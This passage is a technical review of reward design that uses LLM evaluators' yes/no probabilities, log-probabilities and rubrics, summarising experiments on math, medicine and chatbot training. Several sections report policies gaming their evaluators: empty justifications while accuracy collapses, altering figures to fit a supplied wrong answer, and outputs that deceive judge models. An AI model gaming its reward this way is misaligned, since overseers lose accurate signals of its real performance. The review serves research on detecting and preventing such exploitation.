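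Subtracting the "No" logit removes whatever the two logits share. Gallego proposes three rewards that do this:

| Reward | Formula | Value for response A | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes probability | p = logistic(margin) | 0.82 | 0 to 1 |
| Log-odds | log( p / (1 − p) ), which equals the margin | 1.5 | Unlimited |
| Rescaled probability | 10 × (p − 0.5) | 3.2 | −5 to 5 |

The 10 and 0.5 in the last row come from the movie review experiment. Subtracting 0.5 centers the rewards around zero, which can make PPO more stable. Multiplying by 10 effectively weakens the KL penalty, as sharper labels do. Gallego recommends choosing among the three rewards for each task.

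Gallego gives no measurements of the collapse. The only published comparison of the two approaches involves no training. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 500 movie reviews and then judged how positive they were. When the score was the "Yes" token alone, the texts ranked as most negative included apologies and requests for the name of the film. A "Yes" score can be low because the question doesn't fit the text rather than because the answer is no. Contrasting "Yes" with "No" picked out real negative reviews, but that version also used eight questions instead of one, so the contrast may not account for all of the improvement.

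### What ZYN did with very small models

Gallego trained policies with 82 million to 2.7 billion parameters, using evaluators from Google's Flan-T5 family of instruction-tuned models. In the main experiment, a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 completed movie reviews from their first two words. Gallego asked the evaluator whether each review was positive and also asked, "Is this text too repetitive?", swapping "Yes" and "No" for the second question so that "No" raised the reward. The reward was the average of the two results.

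A separate sentiment classifier scored the completions for 64 openings. The average probability of positive sentiment rose from 0.59 to 0.99 for GPT-2 and from 0.61 to 0.99 for the larger GPT-Neo-1.3B. Gallego added the repetition question to keep the text from degenerating, but did not report a run without it. The published averages imply that GPT-2's score on that question rose only from about 0.55 to 0.67, while its score for positivity rose from 0.51 to 0.97. Most of the increase in reward therefore came from sentiment, which a small model can change just by using words of praise.

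Three other questions had no ready-made classifier, so Gallego had gpt-3.5-turbo rate how well each text fitted the question. The rank correlation between these ratings and the yes probabilities was 0.69 for reviews about boring characters, 0.68 for reviews about a thrilling plot and 0.53 for reviews that sound professional. A value of 1 would mean that both evaluators ranked the texts in the same order. With correlations at this level, a policy could learn something other than what the question describes. One completion generated after training got a yes probability of 0.75 for focusing on boring characters, although it complained about the acting and the script and described no characters.

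A detoxification experiment shows that training can succeed with a badly calibrated evaluator. Before training, the evaluator assigned each policy's texts an average probability of containing toxic speech above 0.7, while two hate-speech classifiers flagged at most 11% of the texts. Toxic speech is a broader category than hate speech, but the size of the gap suggests that the evaluator was strongly biased toward "Yes". Even so, training against the evaluator's score cut the 410-million-parameter policy's average hate-speech score from 0.13 to 0.02 on one classifier and from 0.07 to 0.02 on the other.

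The method can steer a model toward or away from the same opinion. Gallego trained GPT-Neo-2.7B on survey questions about gun ownership, with "Is the AI against guns?" as the evaluator's question. The average yes probability rose from 0.39 to 0.72, and when Gallego reversed the sign of the reward, it fell to 0.14. The test had only three questions, and the evaluator used in training also scored the results. Gallego warns that such steering could be used for disinformation.

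None of these experiments includes a policy trained on human labels, so they show that a yes/no question can steer a small model, but not how well it can replace human judgments.

### Log-probability as a reward

Rentschler and Roberts reward a response y to a prompt x with

r(x, y) = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ

where pⱼₖ is the probability that evaluator j gives the wanted answer to question k, and the weights v and w are fixed in advance. The questions are general enough to apply to every response in a dataset, such as "Is the answer correct?" The wanted answer is "YES" followed by a rare symbol that marks its end, and the evaluator's log-probabilities for these tokens are added together.

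A log-probability does not have the flaw of the raw logit, because

log P(Yes) = logit of "Yes" − log Z

where Z is again the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary. Adding 5 to every logit also adds 5 to log Z, so the reward stays the same. The policy can raise the reward only by making "Yes" more probable relative to the other tokens, and the reward can never exceed zero.

It also differs from the yes/no margin. The table assumes that all the probability falls on "Yes" and "No".

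| Yes probability | Log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 |

The two rewards behave alike when failure is almost certain, but when success is almost certain, the margin keeps growing while the log-probability levels off. The log-probability therefore avoids the large reward gaps that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues criticized, but still gives very different rewards to a very bad response and a hopeless one. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar difference when the reward comes from the probability of a known correct answer. Raising that probability from 0 to 0.01 barely changes a reward based on the probability itself but greatly changes one based on the log-probability.

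Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so a response has to do well on every question. The probability of an answer is likewise the product of its token probabilities, so it can change fivefold when one unlikely token goes from 0.01 to 0.05. *RLPR* (2025), which rewards the probability of a known answer, avoids this by averaging the token probabilities. This sensitivity matters little for an answer as short as "YES".

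Two problems from earlier sections affect the log-probability more than the margin. One is that some probability falls on tokens other than "Yes" and "No". In the carpet example, with logits of 4.1 and 2.6, the log-probability of "Yes" is −0.31 if the two words together hold 90% of the probability and −4.81 if they hold 1%. The margin is 1.5 in both cases. A policy trained on the log-probability could therefore gain reward just by making the evaluator more likely to answer in the expected format.

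The evaluator can also have a constant lean toward "Yes", which cancels when one margin is subtracted from another but not when the log-probabilities of "Yes" are subtracted. Responses A and B, with margins of 1.5 and 0.2, have log-probabilities of −0.20 and −0.60, a gap of 0.40. If the evaluator adds 2 to both margins, the gap shrinks to 0.08. The order stays the same, but the policy has much less to learn from.

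### Grade-school mathematics without the answers

The main RLME experiment used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pre-trained model with 4 billion parameters. The same model was also the evaluator, so the evaluator changed during training. For each problem, the policy wrote six solutions, each ending with a number in a box. The evaluator received the problem, the solution and the boxed number, and answered "Is the answer correct?" The update made a solution more likely if its reward was above the average of the six, and less likely if it was below.

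Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Rentschler and Roberts also trained the same model with a reward of 1 for matching the true answer and 0 otherwise. The two accuracy curves stayed close together over six runs.

Most of this rise probably did not come from new mathematical ability. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the untrained model a score of 87.8% on GSM8K when its prompt includes four worked examples. Without examples, it seems to have been able to solve most of the problems but not to present the solutions as the test required. The evaluator's instructions count an answer as incorrect if bad formatting hides it, so the reward also covered presentation. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) cites a finding that rewarding a model merely for producing a box yielded about half the gain of the true reward on MATH-500, a harder test. Lyu's own experiments found almost no such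 effect on GSM8K, but the base models there already boxed nearly all their answers.

The comparison with true answers is still fair because both policies had the same starting point. The policy was also its own evaluator, so it can't have acquired abilities from a stronger one. But a model that can solve almost nine in ten of the problems is likely to be good at checking solutions to them.

Replacing the evaluator with another small model affected accuracy less than replacing the policy did. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3 model worked about as well as the version that changed during training. But with SmolLM3-3B or Gemma 3 4B as the evaluator, accuracy peaked and then began to decline.

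### Reward up, accuracy down

The same decline appeared with self-evaluation when Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had leveled off. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, and included empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

In one problem, Danny has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the right answer is 3. The policy gave the answer 12 before doing any arithmetic, put the total so far at $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

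Rentschler and Roberts attribute the collapse to the evaluator's acquiescence bias. A constant bias toward "Yes" cannot fully explain it, because it would not favor bad solutions over good ones. The policy must have found wording that made "YES" more likely, much as a promise of safety misled the evaluator in the carpet example. The paper does not report asking "Is the answer wrong?" about the same solutions, which would help identify the cause. If the evaluator answered yes to that too, the wording made it agree with anything, whereas a no would mean the wording made it judge the answer correct.

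The paper's loss function has no KL penalty to limit this drift. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a measure of accuracy independent of the evaluator.

### Why more evaluators did not help

A policy that exploits a weakness in one evaluator might not score well with others. To test this, Rentschler and Roberts averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to any evaluator that assigns "YES" a very low probability. If three evaluators put the probability of "YES" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the average is −1.16, which is lower than the −0.69 that results when all four put it at 0.5.

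The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same weakness with a different training method. Zhou had a Qwen3-4B policy answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers, then trained it with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The answer format discouraged written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not widen, so the problem came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

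Other judges accepted more of the policy's wrong answers too, although the policy had never trained against them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

Training directly against the three-judge panel raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and raised that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If plausibility raises every judge's score, any way of combining their votes that counts acceptance in an answer's favor will also reward plausibility.

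Zhou also argues that the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy cannot exceed the policy's error rate, so an accurate policy can gain little by exploiting the judge. When the policy reasoned in writing and got 84% of a related set of problems right, the gap was only 9 points. But the starting accuracy limits the gap only if accuracy doesn't fall during training. RLME's policy was right more than 90% of the time before the collapse, but its accuracy then fell, which allowed a larger gap.

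The judge did much better when it had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, and 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. Zhou then trained with a stricter version of this reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The judge has to be able to solve the problem, though. On programming tasks, committing first made the results worse for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The judge also has to write out a solution, which is slower than reading "yes" and "no" from a single pass.

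### Showing the evaluator a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts had more success with a small number of labels. For a random share of the problems, they put the true answer in the evaluator's prompt before asking whether the policy's answer was correct. Accuracy stayed stable through extended training when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

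The policy does not receive the evaluator's prompt, so it cannot use tricks only on the problems where that prompt lacks the true answer. The logarithm may also help explain why so few true answers are enough. Suppose a persuasive style raises the probability of "YES" for a wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, but the probability is 0.001 when the evaluator has the true answer.

| Problems with the true answer | Gain on the other problems, per 100 | Loss on problems with the true answer |
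|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, log-probability reward | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| 1 in 100, probability reward | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 in 100, log-probability reward | 8.6 | 68 |

With these invented numbers, one true answer in a hundred cancels most of what the policy gains by persuasion, and ten in a hundred make persuasion a clear loss. A reward based on plain probability would barely change with one in a hundred. Rentschler and Roberts did not compare the two rewards.

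They also did not train a policy on the 1% or 10% of true answers alone. Since the model could already solve most of the problems, a small labeled set might have been enough without the evaluator. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with a different label-free reward, based on the policy's confidence in its answers. Adding 3,000 unlabeled math problems to 1,000 labeled ones improved accuracy by only 0.6 points. The gain was larger with only those unlabeled problems on which the policy's progress resembled its progress on labeled ones. With 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled problems, this method beat training on 45,000 labeled ones. *GeoMin* (2026) likewise reports beating fully labeled training with 10% of the labels, by using them to estimate which of the policy's self-assigned rewards to trust. A few true answers can evidently help a lot, but mixing them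 in may not be enough, and RLME's 1% result comes from one policy and one dataset.

### Adding questions about length, reasoning and sources

Because RLME adds up log-probabilities, a second objective needs only another question. Rentschler and Roberts added the question "Is the length of the solution between 200 and 500 characters?" and gave the evaluator the character count. Solutions became almost half as long, with no significant loss of accuracy. A short program could have supplied the same reward, so the experiment mainly confirms that the objectives can be combined.

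A test of honest reasoning is more informative. During training, the policy's prompt included the correct answer to each problem. In the test, it included a random wrong answer, to see whether the policy would solve the problem or justify the number it had been given. In one problem, a program's downloads over three months add up to 366, but the prompt gave the answer as 540. A policy that had learned to rely on the supplied answer calculated 366 twice, then changed the third month's figure from 126 to 300 to reach 540.

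Policies trained on true answers tended to copy the supplied answer, as did those trained with "Is the answer correct?" Copying had always earned the full reward in training. Rentschler and Roberts then trained a policy with a question about whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one. It scored over 80% in the test with misleading answers. The policy learned something from this yes/no question that it could not have learned from a reward for correct answers, because the final answer does not show how the policy reached it.

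The last experiment concerns faithfulness to a supplied text, even where the text contradicts common knowledge. Rentschler and Roberts trained two policies from Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 examples from eight reading-comprehension datasets. They rewarded one only for matching the reference answer, while the other also received a reward based on questions such as whether the text supported its answer.

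| Policy | Average on the eight datasets | DROP, one of the eight | FaithEval, texts with false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8% | 33.3% | 28.2% |
| Reference answers | 62.1% | 50.7% | 61.8% |
| Reference answers and yes/no questions | 57.0% | 24.2% | 70.4% |

The yes/no questions improved faithfulness on FaithEval, which was not part of the training data, but they lowered average accuracy on the eight datasets by 5.1 points. About two-thirds of that loss comes from DROP, where the score fell below that of the untrained model. DROP often requires counting or arithmetic based on a passage. One of the questions asked whether the solution used only information from the text, and the evaluator may have penalized answers that had to be calculated because the text did not state them. The paper does not examine this possibility.

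One of the three questions in the FaithEval experiment included the reference answer and asked whether the policy's answer matched it, so the training used labels, although Rentschler and Roberts describe the improvement as possible without them. They did not test the questions about the text on their own, so the experiment supports adding yes/no questions to labeled training rather than replacing the labels.

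### Principles without a checkable answer

In mathematics, researchers can detect a collapse by comparing the reward with accuracy. If the principle is that advice should be considerate, they can track only the reward during training, and it rises whether the policy improves or learns to exploit the evaluator.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this situation by using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality for general chatbot responses. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its 0-to-9 scores. As in Google's direct scoring, the policy's reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's token probabilities.

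Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason first eventually learned to exploit it, so the judge's scores kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither a KL penalty nor detailed grading criteria for the judge prevented it. The 14-billion-parameter judge had agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so agreement measured before training is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be during training.

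When Liu and colleagues read the responses of policies trained with judges that reasoned first, they found that the policies had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b as well. The policies' high scores from that model had made these judges seem to solve the problem. One small Llama policy won about 90% of its comparisons on a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. Checking the evaluator with a stronger model is therefore not a dependable substitute for having people read the responses.

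The remedies that worked for mathematics are also hard to apply to advice. Zhou's judge can commit to its own answer to a math problem because there is one number to compare, but two good pieces of advice may have little in common. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to grading criteria instead, but leaves this to future work. An evaluator can check any solution the policy writes against the true answer to a math problem, while a person's verdict on one piece of advice doesn't cover the different advice the policy will soon be writing. A closer equivalent to the true answer would be a human-written note on what a good response to that prompt has to do, like the notes that made OpenAI's grading against its Model Spec more accurate. Nobody has shown that such notes on 1% of prompts would prevent a collapse.

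Narrower questions may be safer. RLME's evaluator had little room for error about length because its prompt included the character count. OpenAI's rules cover whether a response contains an apology, which is visible in the text. The question "Is the answer correct?" leaves much more room for persuasion, as do most questions about whether a response is wise, fair or kind.

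## Yes/no judges for rubrics: probabilities compared with written verdicts

A rubric replaces one broad question about a response with a list of narrow ones written for a particular prompt. OpenAI's earlier propositions were similar, but they applied to whole types of request, whereas a rubric can list the facts that a good answer to one medical question needs. The evaluator can write a verdict on each criterion, or the reward can use the probability that the evaluator assigns to "yes". This choice affects how accurate the reward is and how much compute it takes.

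### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts. The models saw a reference answer to each prompt and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, the evaluator judges each criterion separately, and the reward is

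reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

In one prompt, a 65-kilogram man has severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented responses, one that recommends the full 780 mEq and another that recommends 150 and explains why but shows no calculation.

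| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose response | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | No |
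| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The fourth criterion has two parts, and the full-dose response meets only the first. If the evaluator overlooks the second part and answers "Yes", the reward for this dangerous response rises to 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51, which is higher than the reward for the cautious one. Suppose instead that the evaluator gives a yes probability of 0.6 for this criterion and 0 or 1 for each of the others. With the probability in place of c, the reward is (2.0 + 0.7 × 0.6) / 5.3 = 0.46, and the cautious response still scores higher. The formula allows such values, but Gunjal and colleagues used only yes-or-no verdicts.

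In the other version, the evaluator reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on ratings made without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%.

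Rubrics helped most when the evaluator was small. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen evaluator, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 32-billion-parameter evaluator, it scored 26.2% with rubrics and 25.4% without.

The HealthBench gain calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would also have scored well. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is stronger evidence.

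### Written verdicts, margins and probes

Judging every criterion of every response takes a lot of compute, so Xie and colleagues tested whether much smaller evaluators could do it. They got judgments from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: they had the model write a verdict, converted its yes/no margin into a yes probability, and trained a probe on its internal activations at the end of the prompt.

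GPT-4o's verdicts served as the reference for two datasets. One has 1,042 general questions, each with four responses and six criteria. The other has 1,500 science questions from Gunjal and colleagues' collection, each with two responses. In a check of 600 decisions on the general questions, a human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the criteria by weight.

| Evaluator | General: written | General: margin | General: probe | Science: written | Science: margin | Science: probe |
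|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The general scores are weighted accuracy. The science scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, so an evaluator cannot score well by marking every criterion as met.

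Margins did better than written verdicts at every size. The gap must come from the prompts and answer format, from unreadable outputs or from random sampling, because these scores use only the sign of the margin and ignore any extra information in a probability. Given the same prompt, a model that always chose its most probable token would write "Yes" exactly when the margin was positive, unless some third token was more probable than both "Yes" and "No". Here, though, one prompt asked for a 1 or a 0 inside a box and the other asked for "Yes" or "No".

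The probe had an advantage because only it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. The researchers also chose its cutoff using labeled data, which can correct for an evaluator's lean toward "yes", while they left the margin's cutoff at zero. On the science questions, the published error rates imply that the 1.7-billion-parameter model, in its written verdicts, marked as met roughly nine in ten of the criteria that responses had failed. For example, it accepted a response that named hydrogen fusion as the source of a star's energy, although the criterion also required an explanation of how mass becomes energy.

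The margin scored almost as low on the same questions, which suggests a similar bias. Subtracting a constant fitted to a few hundred labeled examples might have recovered much of the loss, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on GPT-4o's verdicts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts then scored 0.902 on the general questions, higher than the original probe. On the science questions, they scored only 0.708, far below the probe, and the margin scored 0.520. Training therefore explains part of the probe's lead, but the activations also seem to contain information about the criteria that is missing from the answer tokens.

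### Policies trained on the judgments

Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, Xie and colleagues trained one policy against each of the four probes and another against the written verdicts of the 8-billion-parameter model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o then graded the policies on 100 new science prompts. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy on the yes/no margin, so their experiment cannot show how well the margin works as a reward.

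| Evaluator used in training | Macro-F1 on science criteria | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate probe, which had 8 billion parameters, produced the worst policy, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this was because its rewards had saturated. In the eight groups of responses they examined late in training, it scored every response above 0.95. The average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005 for this probe, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 0.102 for the written verdicts. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, and it usually divides them by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify meaningless differences. Logit margins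 would still separate responses whose probabilities are all close to 1, but evaluators are often least reliable in that range.

The best probe's lead over the written verdicts, 0.643 to 0.594, could be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, and each evaluator trained only one policy. GPT-4o also supplied both the probe's training labels and the final grades. The probe-trained policy did improve on the starting model. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, a member of the research team preferred the trained policy on 72 and the starting model on 6.

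The difference in judging time is clearer. In total, the written verdicts took 25.0 hours of judging and the probe took 2.3. The whole training run shortened less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging ran in parallel and the other steps took just as long. GPT-4o's labels for the probe cost about $2.43. The probe is faster partly because it uses a smaller model and partly because it produces a judgment in a single pass. A yes/no margin also needs only one pass, so it should take about as long as a probe on a model of the same size, and it doesn't need the labels.

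### When a probability carries more information

A fair comparison of probabilities with verdicts should take both from the same output. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) does this for scores and pairwise choices, comparing the evaluator's most probable answer with the average of all possible answers weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation, the average identified the better response in 79.3% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 72.2% for the most probable score. For GPT-4o the figures were 88.0% and 84.0%.

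Ties account for much of the difference. Llama's top answer gave both responses the same score in 35% of the pairs, and the average picked the better one in 69% of those. A yes/no verdict has only two possible values, so it should produce even more ties on any one criterion. For example, two responses with yes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 would tie because both get "Yes".

Using probabilities also removes sampling noise. Suppose two responses have yes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The first response always scores higher if the probabilities are the scores. If the evaluator instead samples one verdict for each response, the first scores higher 30% of the time, the second scores higher 20% of the time, and they tie 50% of the time.

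Using probabilities instead of written verdicts doesn't help if the evaluator is confidently wrong, because a probability of 0.97 for an unmet criterion gives almost as much reward as a written "Yes".

### How policies exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how often evaluators make such mistakes and what happens to the mistakes during training. The evaluators wrote an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. Their verdicts were compared with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that was not used in training. The table shows errors before training as a share of all criteria judged.

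| Evaluator | False positives, medicine | False negatives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak evaluator and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores leveled off. RLME's reward similarly kept rising during its late collapse.

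Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training evaluator's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. By the end, the panel therefore saw no real improvement in most of what GPT-4o-mini newly rewarded.

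HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak evaluator peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong evaluator was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion, as in the acidosis example. In 35%, the evaluator credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak evaluator made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both. Splitting compound criteria into separate questions might prevent many errors of the first kind.

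A stronger evaluator reduced the harm from an incomplete rubric but did not eliminate it. When judges rated responses without the rubric, policies trained with the strong evaluator lost less than half as much overall quality as those trained with the weak one, in both medicine and science. Even so, a panel of judge models using the rubric preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same panel without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Language models often favor longer answers, but that bias would have favored the trained policy in the judgments made without the rubric.

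The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on whether the content was correct or whether the response left out something undesirable. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Yes probabilities would not fix this, because the evaluator can score only the criteria in the rubric.

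The researchers also found a warning sign that requires no evaluator. They added the rubric to the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and compared the log-probability of those responses with and without the rubric in the prompt. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so it could indicate when to stop training. But the gap measures progress toward following the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

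### Treating criteria as test questions

The weighted sum gives the same reward to any two responses with equal points, whichever criteria they met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They assume that each response has one underlying quality z, and that the probability of meeting a criterion is

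P(met) = Φ( a × (z − b) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's text, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the most probable z given all the verdicts and a bell-curve prior centered on zero.

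Suppose a rubric has two criteria with equal points, a is 1 for both, and the prior has a variance of 1. The first criterion has a difficulty of 0, so an average response meets it half the time. The second has a difficulty of 2, so an average response meets it about 2% of the time. A response that meets only one criterion earns half the points, whichever one it meets. With the new method, it earns 0.62 for meeting only the harder criterion and 0.43 for meeting only the easier one.

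If the second criterion is instead very easy, with a difficulty of −2, a response that fails only the second earns −0.62, and a response that fails only the first earns −0.43. Passing a hard criterion and failing an easy one are both more informative than an ordinary result.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 points over the weighted sum. The difference was negligible with the other two policies (−0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B). Each result comes from one training run. Median responses were also shorter with all three policies, by 11% to 48% on average, which is encouraging given how long responses became in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

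The time saved may matter more than the gain. The same model can estimate which unjudged criterion would reveal most about the current responses. When the researchers used these estimates to choose half the criteria and judged only those, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with every criterion judged. On the medical and science datasets, this shortened each training step by about a quarter.

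The method assumes that every criterion reflects one shared quality, and it ignores the importance weights. If many otherwise good responses to the acidosis question recommended too large a dose, the dosage criterion would be a poor predictor of overall quality, so the method would give it little weight even though it matters most to the patient. On average, this did not hurt results in the main experiment, where the importance-weighted score also rose by 1.7 points.

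### Dropping unreliable criteria

Yazdani and colleagues use one verdict per criterion, but an evaluator may give a different verdict when it judges the same response again. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three evaluators grade 100 fixed responses four times each. The total score changed at least once for 24% of the responses with GPT-6 Astra, 38% with Claude Opus 5 and 60% with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

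Their method samples 16 responses to each prompt and collects five verdicts on every criterion for each response. It then estimates how much of the variation in the average verdicts reflects real differences between responses:

reliability = B / (B + W/5)

B is the variance between responses in the probability of a "yes" verdict, and W is the variance from the evaluator's inconsistency on a single response. If B is 0.04 and W is 0.15, the reliability of an average of five verdicts is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.15 / 5) = 0.57. With a single verdict it would be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.15) = 0.21. The method estimates the probability that a criterion's reliability is at least one half, and if that probability is below 0.55, it drops the criterion for all 16 responses. The criteria with the largest weights are always kept.

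Across five test sets, the new method raised the average score from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The baseline also averaged five verdicts, so the gain comes from dropping criteria. Dropping the same number at random lowered the scores, as did a stricter cutoff of 0.70. In blind comparisons on HealthBench questions, experts preferred the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the new method in 72 of 100 pairs and the baseline in 9.

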